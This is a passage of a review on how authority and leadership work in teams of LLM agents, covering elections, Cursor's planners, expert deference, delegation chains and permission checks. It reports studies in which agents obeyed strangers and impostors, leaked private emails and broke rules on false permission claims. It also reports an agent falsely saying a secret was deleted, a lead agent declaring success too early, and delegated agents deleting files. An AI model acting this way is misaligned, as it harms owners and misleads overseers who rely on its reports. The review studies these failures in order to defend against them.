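| Who decides | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 6 | 120 | 2,016 | Nobody can end a dispute or has to take on the hard jobs |
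| Fixed orchestrator | 3 | 15 | 63 | Everything waits for one agent |
| Layers of managers | 3 | 15 | 63 | Instructions and reports can change at each layer |
| Elected or rotating leader | 3 | 15 | 63 | The group may choose badly, or end up with two leaders |
| The most expert member | 3 | 15 | 63 | The others may ignore the expert or follow the wrong one |
| Permissions tied to a role | 4 | 16 | 64 | The list can't choose between two permitted actions |

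The last row counts links to the checking program. Holding an election or finding the expert can take extra links. If every agent questions every other, that takes as many extra links as a group of equals needs.

An orchestrator in charge of 63 agents has to deal with all of them. If each manager has at most four subordinates, no agent deals with more than five others, but an instruction from the top takes three steps to reach the bottom.

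### Appointed and elected leaders

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of three agents on housework in a simulated home, such as preparing afternoon tea. Without a leader, the agents sent repetitive messages and interrupted one another. When the prompt named a leader, GPT-3.5 teams took about 10% less time, GPT-4 teams 5% less and mixed teams 10% less. Only the GPT-3.5 gain was statistically significant, and only by a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement.

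GPT-4 teams that held an election about every nine steps finished sooner than teams with a fixed leader, again by a one-sided test, but they exchanged far more messages. The agents mostly voted for others, and Guo and colleagues usually couldn't tell whether a vote had a reason. The GPT-3.5 agents ignored the request to hold an election. Mixed teams did better when GPT-4 led them than when GPT-3.5 did.

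Elected leaders had a larger effect in Faulkner and colleagues' version of the fishing game, where they raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and helped the fish stock last longer. In each round, four candidates proposed a policy and the other agents voted. Only the winner saw how much everyone had actually caught, and then reported on it to the group. Voters mostly chose candidates whose prompts told them to maximise the group's reward.

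Groups that held elections did better than groups with a fixed leader or no leader, but they also had four plans to compare instead of one, so some of the benefit may come from having more ideas. Picking one of the four plans at random would show how much the vote itself adds.

An election also fails if the agents disagree about who won. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) let agents message only their neighbours in a network, then asked each whether it was the leader. A network passed if exactly one agent said yes. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash always passed and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 96% of the time, but Llama 4 Scout passed only 38% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 19%. Even the strongest models did worse as networks grew, on average across this and four other coordination tasks.

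These models are old, and choosing a leader in them has a simple solution that needs no language model. Each agent repeats the alphabetically first name it has heard so far. After enough rounds for a message to cross the network, every agent is repeating the same name, and the agent with that name leads.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, has run much larger teams, though its posts report on its own system and are not controlled experiments. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a first attempt with agents of equal status. Each agent claimed a task in a shared file, which it locked while writing. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks made the system more reliable, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes,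 and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

Cursor then separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers spent almost a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

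A follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin), describes how central control failed in the intermediate versions. One lead agent had to plan, hand out tasks, review code, combine the results and judge when the work was finished. It began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce success too early. Another version had an integrator, an agent that checked all the workers' code before it entered the codebase. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it.

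In Cursor's final design, each planner owns one part of the project and can appoint planners for smaller parts. Workers report only to the planner that requested the task, and don't talk to one another. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once.

Planners can still clash. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that two planners sometimes settled the same question differently or kept undoing each other's changes. Cursor told planners to make sure no question was decided in two parts of the project, had agents record decisions in shared documents, and gave conflicting edits to a neutral agent.

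To test the changes, Cursor had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, using only the manual. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old system also built three separate packages for the same database language. Both systems had planners and workers, so a hierarchy alone didn't prevent the conflicts. But Cursor had also replaced the software that stores the code and changed several other things, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

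### Managers that add nothing

The best-controlled comparison favours flat teams, in which no manager can send work back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) varied only this power and kept the roles, prompts, tools and models the same. Giving a manager the power raised token use by 51.5% and improved no measure of quality. Five models acting as judges rated the flat teams' work more useful and more clearly written. Quality fell as the number of revisions rose, though this may be because managers sent weaker drafts back more often.

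Anthropic also found little benefit from a leader. It had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game for 12 hours. Some groups were prompted to choose their own teams, some had set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. These differences in the prompts had little effect, and all the games were bad. As groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the shared code, especially with the older models.

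These results don't necessarily contradict Cursor's. Anthropic gave an agent a title, while Cursor also cut contact between workers, which left them less to argue about. The kind of task may matter too, since a browser, unlike a short document, has thousands of parts that must fit together. *OrgAgent* (2026) draws on management research to suggest that flat groups are more flexible but coordinate less well on complex work.

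### Do groups follow their best member?

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of equals in which one member knew more than the rest. In one task, four agents ranked 15 objects by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and only one agent had the experts' reasoning. The team's ranking had 56% more error than that agent's own. When the prompt told the team which agent was the expert, the team's ranking had 59% more error, so not knowing whom to follow wasn't the main problem.

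The other agents tended to propose a compromise. Suppose an expert ranks an object 13th, everyone else ranks it 5th, and the group takes the average. A team of two would rank it 9th, a team of four 7th, and a team of eight 6th. Pappu and colleagues also found that the gap to the expert grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. Their tests used two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

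They also gave stronger models 100 questions from each of five exams:

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% |
| Specialist science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51% | 60% | 52% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28% | 36% | 29% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% |

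Teams that didn't know which member was the expert fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that is right whenever any member is. The paper wrongly presents these figures as the gap between teams and their expert when they know who the expert is. Teams that did know beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but they had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers named the expert separately for each question, based on which models had answered it well. Without that help, teams scored below the best single model on every test, although only the gap in maths was large.

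Newer models may be better at listening to the one agent that knows something important. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and spread the decisive facts among the members. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the ranking, the team did hardly any worse, perhaps because the others compromised with the saboteur as they would with an expert. A team trained to always defer to experts would lose this protection if the saboteur passed as one.

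### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

An agent has to know whose instructions to follow, as well as when to defer to an expert about what is true. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, memory and control of a computer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and each had an owner.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the request didn't look harmful. This included handing over private emails. Some also accepted an impostor as their owner. One agent adopted rules that an outsider controlled and passed them on to another agent without being asked.

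Several agents misreported what they had done. One agent, trying to protect a stranger's secret, disabled its own access to its owner's email and said the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. A false report like this misleads whoever makes the next decision, including any agent that relies on it.

Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents can't reliably tell whom they serve, whom they are merely talking to and whom their actions affect. They tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent. A language model also receives its owner's orders and a stranger's message as text in the same prompt, so a line naming the owner can't by itself prove who sent a given message.

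The agents also refused to forge emails, and one warned another about a researcher who had made the same suspicious request to both. The same two agents rightly rejected an impostor, but they checked the story through the account whose safety was in question, then treated their agreement as further proof. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't record every failed attempt.

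### Claimed permission and bad examples

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) compared how three newer models behave when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. Some agents learned that another agent had broken the rule, and others received an unproven claim that they had permission.

The bad example led to no violations in 104 runs, whether or not the other agent had got away with it. The claim of permission led to three violations in 52 runs, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which undid its change on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never broke the rule. Three cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate or rank the models, but they suggest that a false claim of authority is more dangerous than a bad example.

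Instructions also affected whether a human found out about the problem. With one version of the instructions, Fable's agents reported it to a human in every run. With another, which told them to stop if the task was flawed, they usually stopped without reporting it.

In teams of three that shared a message board, agents usually checked a colleague's claim before acting on it. This is encouraging, but most of the claims were about files that all three could open. An agent may have no way to check a colleague's claim that the client has approved a payment.

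### Why authority is harder to trace in a larger group

A larger group often serves more principals. Sixty-four agents working for one company have a single principal, but if each works for a different person, there are 2,016 pairs of people whose instructions might conflict. Adding agents that serve the same principal does not add such pairs.

An agent that receives authority from a person may also pass part of it to another agent, and someone then has to track the conditions at every step of the chain (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "transitive delegation problem". Suppose a user asks for a summary of some files. The first agent gives a second agent its full access, and the second tells a third to tidy up, so the third deletes half the files. Every agent had a valid login, but the user never agreed to delete anything.

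If each handover has a 5% chance of losing such a limit, the limit remains after three handovers 86% of the time and after eight handovers 66% of the time. But the number of handovers doesn't have to grow as fast as the group. With four subordinates per manager, 64 agents need three handovers from top to bottom and 1,000 agents need only five.

Withdrawing authority is harder still. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may continue delegated work after its manager has changed the plan, or keep a copy of data it is no longer allowed to read. Every agent that received a permission must therefore learn when it ends.

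A larger society also has more agents that can receive and repeat a false claim. If each agent independently accepts a made-up permission 5% of the time, sending it to four agents fools at least one of them 19% of the time, and sending it to 64 fools at least one 96% of the time. An agent that accepts the claim may then repeat it as fact, and the next agent hears it from a colleague instead of a stranger. Zhou and Zhang propose separating information from authority. For example, a document can contain the address of the client's office without having the power to approve a payment.

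### Which remedies have been tested

**Verified identity** would make impostors easier to detect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) links each agent to a responsible human through a credential that nobody can forge. For example, Alice can let her agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates. But in Shapira and colleagues' study, many of the people the agents obeyed hadn't pretended to be the owner, so proof of identity would have helped only if something had then refused their requests. Identity also seems not to have been enough in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, where signed records made crimes easier to prove but didn't clearly reduce them until a program blocked the actions.

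**Explicit permissions** state what an agent may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo, and permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare. It also proposes limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can do a job may be a poor judge of who else can be trusted with it.

**Limits on delegation** have had the most direct test. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's authority S by the resources R it may use, the actions A it may take, the kinds of data D it may see and the combinations of actions X that it must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, a program outside the model computes

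S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent may do only what both its manager's authority and its own role allow (∩), and it inherits every prohibition from either (∪). If the manager may read files and send email, and the new agent's role allows it to read and delete files, the new agent may only read them. The prohibitions include combinations of actions that are each harmless alone, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the company.

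Muruaga proved that the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase along such a chain, and tested the program on 99 chains of two to eight steps. In one set of simulated attacks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The design protects against harmful combinations only if someone has listed them all, and it doesn't stop an agent from making a bad decision within its permissions.

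*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the popular idea of narrowing authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a consensus.

**A named human for each decision** seems to have the least evidence behind it. It would settle whether to blame the owner, the person who made the request, the developer of the framework or the company behind the model, a question Shapira and colleagues leave open. But if each agent takes ten important actions a day and a person spends one minute on each, four agents need 40 minutes of attention and 64 need almost 11 hours. The person would soon approve actions without reading them. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo would help, if the software can recognise them.

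### The case for central control, and the case against

Central control is most useful when agents' decisions have to fit together. Chugh and colleagues' scheduling agents got stuck partly because nobody had said who could postpone a meeting. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams did better than independent ones on most tasks because an orchestrator could check results before combining them. A single decision-maker also gives people someone to ask when something goes wrong.

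The case against central authority is that it can be slow, mistaken or dishonest. In Cursor's system, the integrator held up hundreds of workers, and the lead agent broke down under too many duties. A group of equals can dilute a saboteur's advice, but workers who simply follow orders can't do that if the saboteur is the orchestrator. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues made the host of their town cheat, it could exempt its own agents and convict innocent ones.

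Much of this disagreement goes away if a group separates deciding what to do from checking what is allowed. Deciding takes judgement, and a language model that reviews everyone's work will eventually delay the others. Checking a permission is much faster. Muruaga's program took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of its checks on an otherwise idle computer, so it could do about 4,000 a second, one at a time. Cursor's new system peaked at about 1,000 code changes a second. A group could therefore divide its decisions among several planners, each with its own area, and still have one program check every action.

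Someone would still have to own that program. A company that runs all the agents can reasonably run it too. When the agents belong to rival companies, each company has a reason to distrust a checker that another controls, so each would need to keep and check its own copy of the record.
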